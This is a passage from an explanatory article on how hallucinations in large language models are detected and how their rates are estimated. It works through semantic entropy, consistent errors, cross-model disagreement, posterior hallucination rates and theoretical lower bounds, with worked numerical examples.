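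The grouping can also go wrong. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year alone does not entail the exact day, so the answers fell into two groups and the method classified them as a confabulation, although the reference answer was just 1998.

### The experiments in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five sets: general trivia (TriviaQA), Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic problems (SVAMP). They withheld any accompanying text because the models made too few errors to study when given it. Six open models (three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one of Mistral) gave single-sentence answers, which GPT-4 graded against the reference answers.

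The main metric was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it scores an answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
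| P(True) | Shows the model its own sampled answers and reads the probability it gives to its best answer being true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of the answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Predicts correctness from the model's internal activations, after training on graded answers | 0.687 |

These are averages over 30 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy scored a wrong answer higher than a right one about four times in five, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. It needs no graded examples, whereas embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different set. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its gap with semantic entropy may be smaller for stronger models. Later comparisons by other researchers are more mixed. For example, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language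 Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) found that simple agreement among five answers did slightly better than semantic entropy on mathematics problems with a small Qwen model.

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be on the remaining questions if it refused the riskiest ones, which they call rejection accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it refuses the 20 with the highest entropy, and 15 of those would have been wrong, it gets 55 of the remaining 80 right, or 69%. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, rejection accuracy was also highest for semantic entropy.

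### Checking a biography claim by claim

The experiments with longer texts tested GPT-4, which wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Software split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers checked each by hand and found 45 false.

Resampled paragraphs or sentences can't be compared directly, since one version might cover a person's family and another their career. So for each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answers each question three times. The researchers then calculate the discrete entropy over those three answers plus the original claim. If a biography says someone was born in Leeds and the new answers are Leeds, Leeds and York, the split is 3/1 and the entropy is 0.56. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions. When more than half the answers to a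 question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set its entropy to the maximum, so abstaining on a follow-up question counts against the original claim.

This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It also did better than a version of P(True), although P(True) became slightly more accurate once the system had discarded a fifth of the claims. The evidence is limited because the test included only 45 false claims, all from a single model. Farquhar and colleagues report that the main source of error was the difficulty of writing well-aimed questions. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each claim requires 18 new answers.

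### Getting from a ranking to a rate

An AUROC of 0.79 does not measure how often a model is wrong. Suppose a model answers five questions and gets two wrong. The wrong answers have entropies of 0.90 and 0.50, and the right ones 0.69, 0 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the model then answers three more questions correctly, again with entropies of 0.69, 0 and 0, the AUROC is still 0.83, from ten pairs out of twelve, but the share of wrong answers drops from 40% to 25%. Doubling every entropy would also leave the AUROC unchanged, so an entropy of 0.90 does not correspond to any fixed chance of error.

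To get a rate, someone has to grade a sample of answers and find out how often answers at each level of entropy are wrong. If $e_b$ is the share of graded answers in entropy band $b$ that were wrong, and $w_b$ is the share of new, ungraded answers that fall in that band, the estimated error rate over all the new answers is

$$\hat r = \sum_b w_b\, e_b$$

Suppose 60% of the high-entropy answers in the graded sample were wrong, as were 10% of the low-entropy ones. If 30% of the new answers have high entropy, their estimated error rate is $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1$, or 25%. Simply reporting the share of high-entropy answers would give 30%.

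The estimate is reliable only while the model and the questions resemble those in the graded sample, and a small change can make it misleading. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, leaving the trained parameters unchanged. In the 8-billion-parameter model, final answers with a high probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on. Anyone who graded a sample in one mode and applied the result to the other would have put more trust in the wrong answers.

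Even a detector that only flags suspect answers needs some of this grading, because someone has to choose the score at which it flags them. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) makes the grading an explicit first step. An accepted judge labels a set of answers as hallucinations or not, and a statistical test then compares new answers with that set. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that automatic detection is impossible for a detector that learns only from correct examples, but becomes possible once experts supply labelled errors.

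### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to avoid sampling, which they say takes five to ten times as much computation as a normal answer. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at every token it processes. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts some property from those numbers.

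To train a probe, the researchers have a model answer a question once and save the hidden state at a chosen point. They then sample ten more answers, calculate their semantic entropy, and label the question high or low. After repeating this for many questions, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state. They don't need to know the correct answers to the training questions. The trained probe needs only one answer. It can also use the hidden state at the end of the question, so a system could decline before the model generates any answer.

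In one check, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. On kinds of questions absent from the training data, these probes beat probes trained directly on right and wrong answers by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, depending on the model, but they did not match full sampling.

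A probe needs access to the model's hidden states, which most customers of commercial models do not have. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls detectors that need this access white-box and those that need only the text black-box. The discrete form of semantic entropy is black-box.

### Errors that don't vary

A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would still miss the model that answers "2021" ten times out of ten. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such cases. They had each model answer a question once by greedy decoding and then drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they classed it as a consistent error. They then tested detectors separately on consistent errors and on errors that varied, mixing each kind with an equal number of right answers. These are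 the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on graded answers | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is 0 when every sample agrees. A consistent error therefore can't have higher entropy than a right answer, and it has lower entropy whenever the samples for the right answer vary. The results for token probability and the trained probe are more informative because these methods don't compare samples, yet they also did worse on consistent errors. The model's own numbers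 therefore seem to contain less evidence of these errors, whichever method is used to read them.

How much this matters depends on how common such errors are. If a share $q$ of a model's errors are consistent, the AUROC over all its errors is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{varying}} + q\,A_{\text{consistent}}$$

With the values in the table, semantic entropy would score about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were consistent and 0.63 if three fifths were. The same detector could therefore perform much worse on one model than on another.

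Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects confabulations but does not address errors a model has learned from false training data, or systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that it is unhelpful to use one word for such different faults. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the paper, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic ones.

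That is a fair reply to the charge of overclaiming, but the method's usefulness then depends on confabulations being a large share of errors. Farquhar and colleagues think they are, because embedding regression can in principle learn to detect every kind of error and still did worse than semantic entropy. This is fairly weak evidence, since the regression was trained on only 400 questions from each set and could have done badly for that reason alone.

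Newer models may also make a different mix of errors. Tan and colleagues found that in larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that vary became much rarer while consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Althoubi's experiment points the same way for reasoning. For a problem with $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ give the particular wrong answer $a$, he calculates the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

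$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so a user may well see fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors are more alike. The figure excludes right answers, so a model that gives five right answers and three identical wrong ones scores 1, although semantic entropy would still detect the disagreement between the right and wrong answers.

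*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a test of more recent commercial models on 48 hard multiple-choice science questions, with ten samples for each. Claude Opus 4.7 had an agreement score of 0.8 or more on 88% of the questions, but its most common answer was right on only 58%. It was therefore highly consistent but wrong on at least 14 of the 48 questions, and someone who took agreement as a sign of truth would have accepted those answers. The sample is small, the testers could not control the temperature, and agreement is more likely with four options than with an open question.

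### Asking a different model

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, suggest addressing this blind spot by measuring calibration. Measuring calibration can show that a model is overconfident in general, but it requires graded answers and can't identify which new answer is false.

Most of the recent repairs bring in another model. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use such differences without any graded answers. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two answers from the model under test, $q$ an answer from another model, and $s$ a measure of similarity in meaning between 0 and 1. Then, averaging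 over many answers,

$$U_{\text{within}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r, r')], \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r, q)]$$

and the difference between the two is the part that only other models can reveal. If the tested model always answers 2021, three other models always answer 2019 and a fourth always answers 2021, the disagreement within the model is 0 but the total is 0.75 (taking $s$ as 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise).

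Hamidieh and colleagues added disagreement between models to disagreement within one model, and tested the combined measure with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten kinds of task. They drew two answers from each model, which took the same number of samples as drawing ten from one. The combined measure ranked errors better than disagreement within one model did. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, other models disagreed clearly more with the wrong ones than with the right ones. The method worked best on tasks with a single right answer, such as factual questions and translation. It can't help when the other models make the same mistake, and models trained on much the same web text will share some misconceptions.

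*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes handing a question to a stronger model when two models disagree. A second model may therefore help mainly because it knows more. Tan and colleagues' combined probe, in the last row of their table, gives some evidence on this. It takes a weighted combination of a probe on the original model and a probe on a second model that reads the same answer. When the original was Qwen2.5-7B and the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight on the original was zero. The 7B model's own hidden states added nothing, so the combined probe relied entirely on the larger model. A developer whose model is already the strongest available has no stronger model to use this way. Smaller second models, with 3 billion parameters, still helped, but they raised the AUROC on consistent errors only from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845.

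## Can a hallucination rate be calculated from the model's probabilities alone?

Semantic entropy ranks answers by risk, but someone still has to grade a sample to turn the ranking into a rate. A model's probabilities suggest a way to skip the grading. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected error rate over $N$ questions is

$$\hat r = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the model's answer to question $x_i$. Three answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an expected error rate of 30%. But checking that a model is calibrated takes graded answers, and not every model is, as GPT-4 showed after post-training.

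In the journal *Mathematics* in 2023, Minhyeok Lee proposed an early mathematical definition of hallucination in GPT models as low-probability output that is implausible in its context and inconsistent with the real world. He used the entropy of the next token to measure the model's uncertainty, and argued that even a well-trained model will sometimes hallucinate because it has to produce a token even when several are about equally likely. The definition covers a model that occasionally gives the wrong date for the Ebola vaccine, such as 2018, but not one whose most likely answer is a wrong date, such as 2021. It also doesn't provide a way to calculate a rate from the probabilities alone, because they don't identify which tokens are inconsistent with the world. Lee did not apply the definition to a real model and left testing on real tasks as an open problem.

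### The hidden task behind a prompt

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, use a standard that probabilities can express. They study in-context learning, in which a model continues a pattern from worked examples in the prompt, without further training. One of their prompts has four news snippets labelled Sports, Science, World and Business, followed by an unlabelled snippet about British canoeists. They sampled 24 labels from Llama-2-7B. Six were wrong (three were "Olympics" and the others were "Other", "Athletics" and "Entertainment"), so the hallucination rate was 25%. This rate divides by the number of responses sampled for one question, whereas most published rates divide by a number of questions.

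"Olympics" is a fair description of the snippet. It is wrong only because the examples call for the name of a news section. Jesson and colleagues therefore suppose that a hidden task, $f$, produced the examples. They also assume that the model behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which gives each possible task a weight according to how well it explains the examples and then averages the tasks' predictions:

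$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, f)\, p(f \mid D)\, df$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ is the new question, $y$ is an answer, and $p(f \mid D)$ is the weight on task $f$.

Jesson and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it falls outside the task's $(1-\epsilon)$-likely set, a set of answers that together have a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ under that task. To build the set, they rank answers by their log-probability under the task and remove those below the $\epsilon$-quantile, the value below which a share $\epsilon$ of the log-probabilities falls. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and numerical answers that follow a bell curve, the likely set is the central 95% interval. A model that had learned such a task perfectly would still hallucinate 5% of the time under this definition.

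Write $A(f, x)$ for the likely set, and $f^*$ for the task that really produced the examples. The true hallucination rate is the probability that the model's answer falls outside the real task's likely set. The posterior hallucination rate averages the same probability over all the tasks that could explain the examples, using the model's weights:

$$\text{THR}(x) = P\big(y \notin A(f^*, x)\big), \qquad \text{PHR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(f \mid D)}\Big[P\big(y \notin A(f, x)\big)\Big]$$

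In both cases $y$ is drawn from the model's own predictions, $p(y \mid x, D)$.

Suppose only two tasks could explain the news prompt. One is to name the section, which always gives "Sports". The other is to name any fitting topic, which gives "Olympics" 60% of the time and "Sports" 40%. If the model gives the section task a weight of 0.7, it answers "Sports" with probability $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$ and "Olympics" with probability 0.18. "Olympics" is a hallucination under the section task but not under the topic task. If the section task is the real one, the true hallucination rate is 18%, but the posterior rate is $0.7 \times 0.18$, or 12.6%.

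Now suppose the model puts a weight of only 0.01 on the section task, which is still the real task. The model answers "Olympics" 59% of the time, so the true rate is 59%. The posterior rate is $0.01 \times 0.59$, or 0.6%, because "Olympics" is acceptable under the task with the most weight. The posterior rate reflects only the model's uncertainty about the task, so a model that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong task gets a very low estimate.

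### Estimating the rate from generated examples

A language model doesn't report its weights on possible tasks, and may not have any. Jesson and colleagues get around this with Doob's theorem, a result in probability theory which implies that, under general conditions, an unlimited supply of examples identifies the task that produced them. They have the model write more examples itself and treat the longer prompt as a stand-in for one possible task. The procedure has four steps:

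1. Starting from the real examples, the model generates further pairs of questions and answers. Each pair joins the prompt before the model generates the next.
2. Using this longer prompt, the researchers sample $K$ answers to the question of interest, record their log-probabilities and find the $\epsilon$-quantile.
3. Using the original prompt, they sample $K$ fresh answers to the same question. They calculate the log-probability of each one under the longer prompt and count the share that falls below the quantile.
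4. They repeat all this with $M$ different sets of generated examples and average the shares.

If $D_j$ is the $j$-th longer prompt and $Q_j$ is its quantile, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{PHR}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\log p(y_{jk} \mid x, D_j) < Q_j\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the fresh answer $y_{jk}$ falls below the quantile and 0 otherwise. The paper presents the procedure as two algorithms, one for the second and third steps and an outer one that generates the examples and averages the results. With three longer prompts and 50 fresh answers for each, of which 10, 12 and 2 fall below the quantile, the estimate is 24 out of 150, or 16%.

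The procedure needs no correct answers apart from those in the original examples, but it needs a lot of sampling. In their tests on language tasks, Jesson and colleagues used ten longer prompts and $K = 50$, which comes to 1,000 sampled answers per question. This was practical because every answer was a label they could identify from its first token.

### How close the estimates came

Testing the estimate directly requires a setting where the true rate is known. Jesson and colleagues created one by training a small model, with an architecture close to Llama 2, on 8,000 sequences of numbers. Each sequence was generated by a different random function, with some noise added. For new functions, the researchers could calculate the true rate and compare it with the estimate. Across 200 test functions, both rates fell as the prompt included more examples. They matched closely when the prompt had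 few examples, but the estimate tended to be too low when it had more.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The model's predictions may differ from those of an exact Bayesian predictor, and the posterior rate is a different quantity from the true rate. To find out which was responsible, they also tested the model on linear and polynomial functions, for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer. The model's predictions had a calibration error below 4%, and its estimates came close to the exact posterior rate. They conclude that the difference between the posterior rate and the true rate explains the low estimates.

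That conclusion seems doubtful. The posterior rate is by definition an average of the true rate over possible tasks. Exact posterior rates would be too high for some functions and too low for others, but about right on average, if the test functions came from the same source as the training functions. A consistent shortfall therefore suggests a problem with the model. The further test also gave the model at most eight examples of simple functions, whereas the shortfall was largest with long prompts.

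For language, Jesson and colleagues used six labelled text datasets, with 2 to 32 examples in the prompt. The tasks included deciding whether a film review is positive (SST2), whether a sentence is subjective, which section a news item belongs to (AG News), and whether two medical questions mean the same thing. Because nobody knows the hidden task for real text, they compared the estimate with two substitutes.

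One substitute is the "model hallucination rate", which uses real examples from the task in place of the generated ones. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the estimate followed this rate on all six sets, for both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. This shows that generated examples work about as well as real ones for the calculation. But the same model judges which answers are likely in both cases, so the agreement doesn't show that those answers are correct.

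The other substitute is the ordinary error rate, the share of sampled answers that differ from the correct label. This comparison uses an $\epsilon$ of 0.75. With two possible labels, every answer then counts as a hallucination except the one the longer prompt makes most likely. This definition is closer to what people mean by a wrong answer.

| Model | Estimate close to the error rate | Estimate far from the error rate |
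|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Film reviews, subjectivity, news sections | Medical questions and two sets on whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and WNLI) |
| Gemma-2-9B | The same three sets, medical questions, RTE | WNLI |

On the film reviews, the estimate of Llama-2-7B's error rate was off by about four percentage points on average and accounted for about 70% of the variation in that rate ($R^2 = 0.70$). That is a good result for a method that uses no graded answers beyond those in the prompt. On the three sets where the estimate failed, Llama-2-7B did little better than guessing.

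The method can still work when a model performs poorly. Gemma-2-9B was also close to guessing on the medical questions, but the estimate still followed its error rate, which surprised the researchers. This may be because a model can score near chance in two ways. Its answers may vary from sample to sample, which produces a high estimate, or it may give a stable answer to each question and be right about half the time, which produces a low one.

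Jesson and colleagues say they estimate only the hallucinations that come from too few relevant examples in the prompt, not those that come from a model's inability to do the task. For example, they use the integral of $x^2$ from −3 to 3, which is 18. A model that can integrate may still be unsure whether the user wants a number, a word or a fraction, and more examples would settle that. If a model never learned calculus, even many examples may not help, and the posterior rate does not cover its errors. Without graded answers, a user can't easily tell which of these models they have.

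### Do language models predict like Bayesians?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the assumption behind the method. Suppose a model sees the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin and then generates further tosses itself. Those invented tosses contain no new information about the coin. Averaged over many runs, the model's probability of heads should therefore be the same for the next toss as for a toss much later in the sequence. For observations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and any number of steps $k$,

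$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

Statisticians call this the martingale property. Any Bayesian predictor has it when the order of the observations doesn't matter, so a model that lacks it under that condition is not a Bayesian predictor.

With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures were more common with 100 generated tosses. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the range. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly departed from it in a test with invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly with more data than a Bayesian predictor's would. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and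 artificial.

The posterior hallucination rate relies on Doob's theorem, which requires an unlimited number of examples, but a model's predictions may drift more as it generates more examples. Falck and colleagues point out that if each generated item has a probability $p$ of going astray, the probability that at least one of $m$ items does so is $1 - (1-p)^m$ (treating the items as independent). With $p = 1\%$, this is 5% for five items and 63% for a hundred. Jesson and colleagues generated only five examples per prompt in their language tests. When they used ten on the film reviews, the average error in predicting Llama-2-7B's error rate rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.5 percentage points, although in theory more examples should have reduced it.

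Stopping early causes errors too. If the generated examples in the two-task illustration leave the model as unsure of the task as before, "Sports" still has a probability of 0.82 and "Olympics" 0.18 under the longer prompt. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, both are in the likely set, so the estimate is zero instead of 12.6%. The number of samples also matters, because with $K = 50$ the 5% quantile depends on the two or three least likely answers, which will differ from one run to the next.

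Jesson and colleagues reply that the tests by Falck and colleagues are strict and that the Bayesian assumption can be useful without being exactly true. Their results on film reviews and news support this. But they learned where the assumption was good enough by comparing the estimates with graded answers, which isn't possible for a new task without an answer key.

The method is harder to apply to ordinary chatbot questions. A person who asks when the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine gives no worked examples, so the prompt contains little evidence about a task. The calculation also requires the log-probability of an answer given the prompt, which some companies do not provide. With four possible labels, a user could estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how often each label appears, but long answers rarely recur word for word. Long answers also bring back the problem of wording,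 because an unusual phrasing of a correct answer could have a low enough log-probability to count as a hallucination.

### Putting a budget on information

Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, also link hallucination to a lack of information, but they calculate a limit on how often a system can succeed. They study models that judge a claim from a set of retrieved passages. These models may change their answers when the passages are reordered, so they average over several orders.

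Let $q$ be the average probability that the model gives to the correct result, and let $p$ be the success rate that someone wants. Chlon and colleagues prove that reaching $p$ requires an "information budget" $\bar\Delta$ of at least

$$\bar\Delta \;\geq\; p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here in nats. For $q = 0.10$ and a target of 95%, it is $0.95 \ln 9.5 + 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.90)$, or 1.99 nats. The formula also gives the highest success rate possible with a given budget. For $q = 0.10$, that rate is 49.5% with 0.5 nats, 68.9% with 1 nat, and 95.1% with 2 nats. The calculated risk of hallucination with 1 nat is therefore at least 31%.

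The researchers turn this into a rule for answering or abstaining. The system divides its budget by the required budget, and answers only if the result is at least 1. To be cautious, it calculates the required budget from the lowest probability that any order of the passages produced. If that probability is 0.10, a budget of 2.0 nats is just enough. If it is 0.02, the required budget rises to 3.52 nats, the ratio is 0.57, and the system abstains.

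The calculator can't produce a hallucination rate from the model's probabilities alone, because it also needs the budget, which is the average divergence between the model's predictions and a reference distribution. The reference has to come from outside the model, such as from a database, a set of software tests or a verifier with known calibration. Chlon and colleagues say their method doesn't cover settings with no such source. In the lay summary of *Predictable Compression Failures* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, they describe their goal as making checkable decisions more reliable, not solving hallucination in open-ended text.

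The rule can also give strange results when the reference is the correct answer, as it was in the paper's experiments. The budget then becomes the average of $-\ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer under order $k$. The budget therefore grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. If every order gives it only 0.10, the budget is 2.30 nats, which exceeds the 1.99 needed, so under the formula the model should answer even though it strongly favours the wrong result. The paper's first version reported that the budget rose by 0.375 nats with each additional supporting passage, but the later version reports that it fell by the same amount.

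The finding that evidence helps doesn't depend on this formula. In a randomized experiment with four passages per question, Chlon and colleagues varied how many supported the answer. Increasing the number from zero to three raised accuracy by 45.6 percentage points and lowered hallucinations by 17.6 points.

Chlon and colleagues tested the rule on 528 questions, using a version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned on similar material. The model abstained on 24.1% of the questions, and they reported a hallucination rate between 0% and 0.7% on the rest. They counted hallucinations with a separate pass-or-fail test, which they note need not agree with accuracy. Only 80.5% of the answers were correct, so counting every wrong answer would give an error rate of 19.5%. The rule also used the correct answers to calculate its budget, so the result doesn't show how well it would work for someone who lacks them.

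### Ignorance or several right answers?

A model's answers can vary because it doesn't know the answer or because the question has several. Someone who asks for the name of a Scottish city should expect different replies, and a high entropy there is no sign of error. Jesson and colleagues separate the two sources of variation by subtracting the average entropy that would remain if the task were known from the total entropy:

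$$I(Y; F \mid x, D) = H(Y \mid x, D) - \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(f \mid D)}\big[H(Y \mid x, f)\big]$$

The difference is called mutual information. In the two-task illustration with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total entropy is 0.47 nats. Of this, 0.20 comes from the freedom the topic task allows, and the remaining 0.27, the mutual information, comes from uncertainty about which task is right. On synthetic data, mutual information correlated strongly with the posterior hallucination rate.

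The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another approach. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), by Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, uses repeated prompting to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from gaps in what it has learned. The method adds one of the model's earlier answers to the prompt, asks the question again, and measures how much the new answer depends on the old one. If the model has learned several right answers, adding one of them to the prompt should make little difference to the probabilities of the others. If it hasn't learned the answer, it may repeat whatever answer the prompt contains.

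Suppose a model gives each of two possible answers half the time, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. If its second response doesn't depend on its first, the mutual information between the responses is 0. If the second repeats the first 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. Entropy alone would not distinguish the two cases. Mutual information could still mislead if the model avoids repeating itself, because its second response would then also depend on its first.

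Mutual information shares two limits with semantic entropy. It can't be turned into a hallucination rate without graded answers, and it misses consistent errors because it is zero when the model gives the same answer whatever the prompt suggests.

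## Can theory predict a minimum hallucination rate?

The methods so far all start from a model's answers or probabilities. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, instead derived a minimum hallucination rate from how often facts recur in the training data. The 20% minimum for birthday facts in the first section comes from this result, which relies on an old statistical method for estimating the chance of seeing something new.

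### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a birdwatcher records ten birds: four robins, three sparrows, a wren, a heron and an owl. Good–Turing estimation uses this list to estimate the chance that the next bird is of a species not yet recorded. The estimate is the share of recorded birds whose species appears only once, here three out of ten, or 30%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, from an idea of Alan Turing's.

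To see why, we can take one of the ten birds off the list at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It counts as new only if no other bird on the list shares its species, which is true of three of the ten. More exactly, if species $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected share of birds seen once in $n$ sightings is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and the expected chance that the next bird is new is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$. The two sums are nearly equal in a large sample, because $1-p_i$ is close to 1 for rare species and common species add almost nothing to either sum. The method works for any distribution, and its error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

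Kalai and Vempala apply this to facts. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training statements. Suppose the data contain 100 birthday statements, ten about each of eight famous people and one about each of 20 others. The monofact rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 people, or 71%, appear only once. This rate estimates the chance that the next birthday statement will be about a person who does not appear in the training data.

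### From unseen facts to false statements

The theory covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document states at most one such fact and that the training data contain no errors. They also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The hallucination rate here is the share of statements the model generates without a prompt that are false.

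The theory also depends on a special kind of calibration, which compares groups of statements that a model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability matches how often its statements occur in real text. For example, if a model generates each of 1,000 lunch statements with a probability of 0.0001, those statements should together make up 10% of real lunch statements. Miscalibration is the total mismatch across groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

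Now suppose the monofact rate is 20%. About 20% of new, true statements will then be ones that the model has not seen. A calibrated model has to place about 20% of its own probability on unseen statements too. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the hallucination rate $r$ satisfies

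$$r \;\geq\; \hat m - \text{Mis} - \frac{3}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{falsehoods}} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\hat m$ is the monofact rate, Mis is the miscalibration, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The third term allows for unseen statements that happen to be true and for groups that mix seen and unseen statements. The last allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

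Suppose there are a million false lunch statements for every true one, the data contain a million lunch statements, and we want 99% confidence. The last two terms are then 0.03 and 0.62 percentage points. With a monofact rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19.3% of the time. The minimum falls to about 14% if the model's miscalibration is 5 points, and there is no minimum if it is 20 points.

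This version of the theorem gives no useful bound for birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so at 99% confidence the third term subtracts $300/364$, or about 82 percentage points, from the bound.

The theorem concerns errors on facts the model never saw. The model may perfectly remember the facts it saw once, which are used only to estimate how many it never saw.

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about books and articles, whose titles usually appear many times in the training data. Models are notorious for inventing references, so those errors need another explanation.

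### Writing a valid answer and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI later reached a more general result by comparing two tasks, writing a valid response and judging whether a given response is valid. The judging task uses a hypothetical test in which half the examples are valid responses and half are drawn at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can be used for this task by classifying a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors, and as an error otherwise.

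If $|V|$ is the number of valid responses, they prove that

$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times (\text{error rate in judging}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - d$$

Here $d$ is a narrower measure of miscalibration, the difference between how often real text and the model's own text exceed the threshold. With prompts, the middle term uses the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

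The proof covers the two mistakes the model can make as a judge. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it also writes that error at least that often. If it rejects valid responses, some real text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model has to put an equal share of its own output there. Valid responses below the threshold can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of that share consists of errors. The formula doubles the judging error because each kind of mistake affects only half of the judging test.

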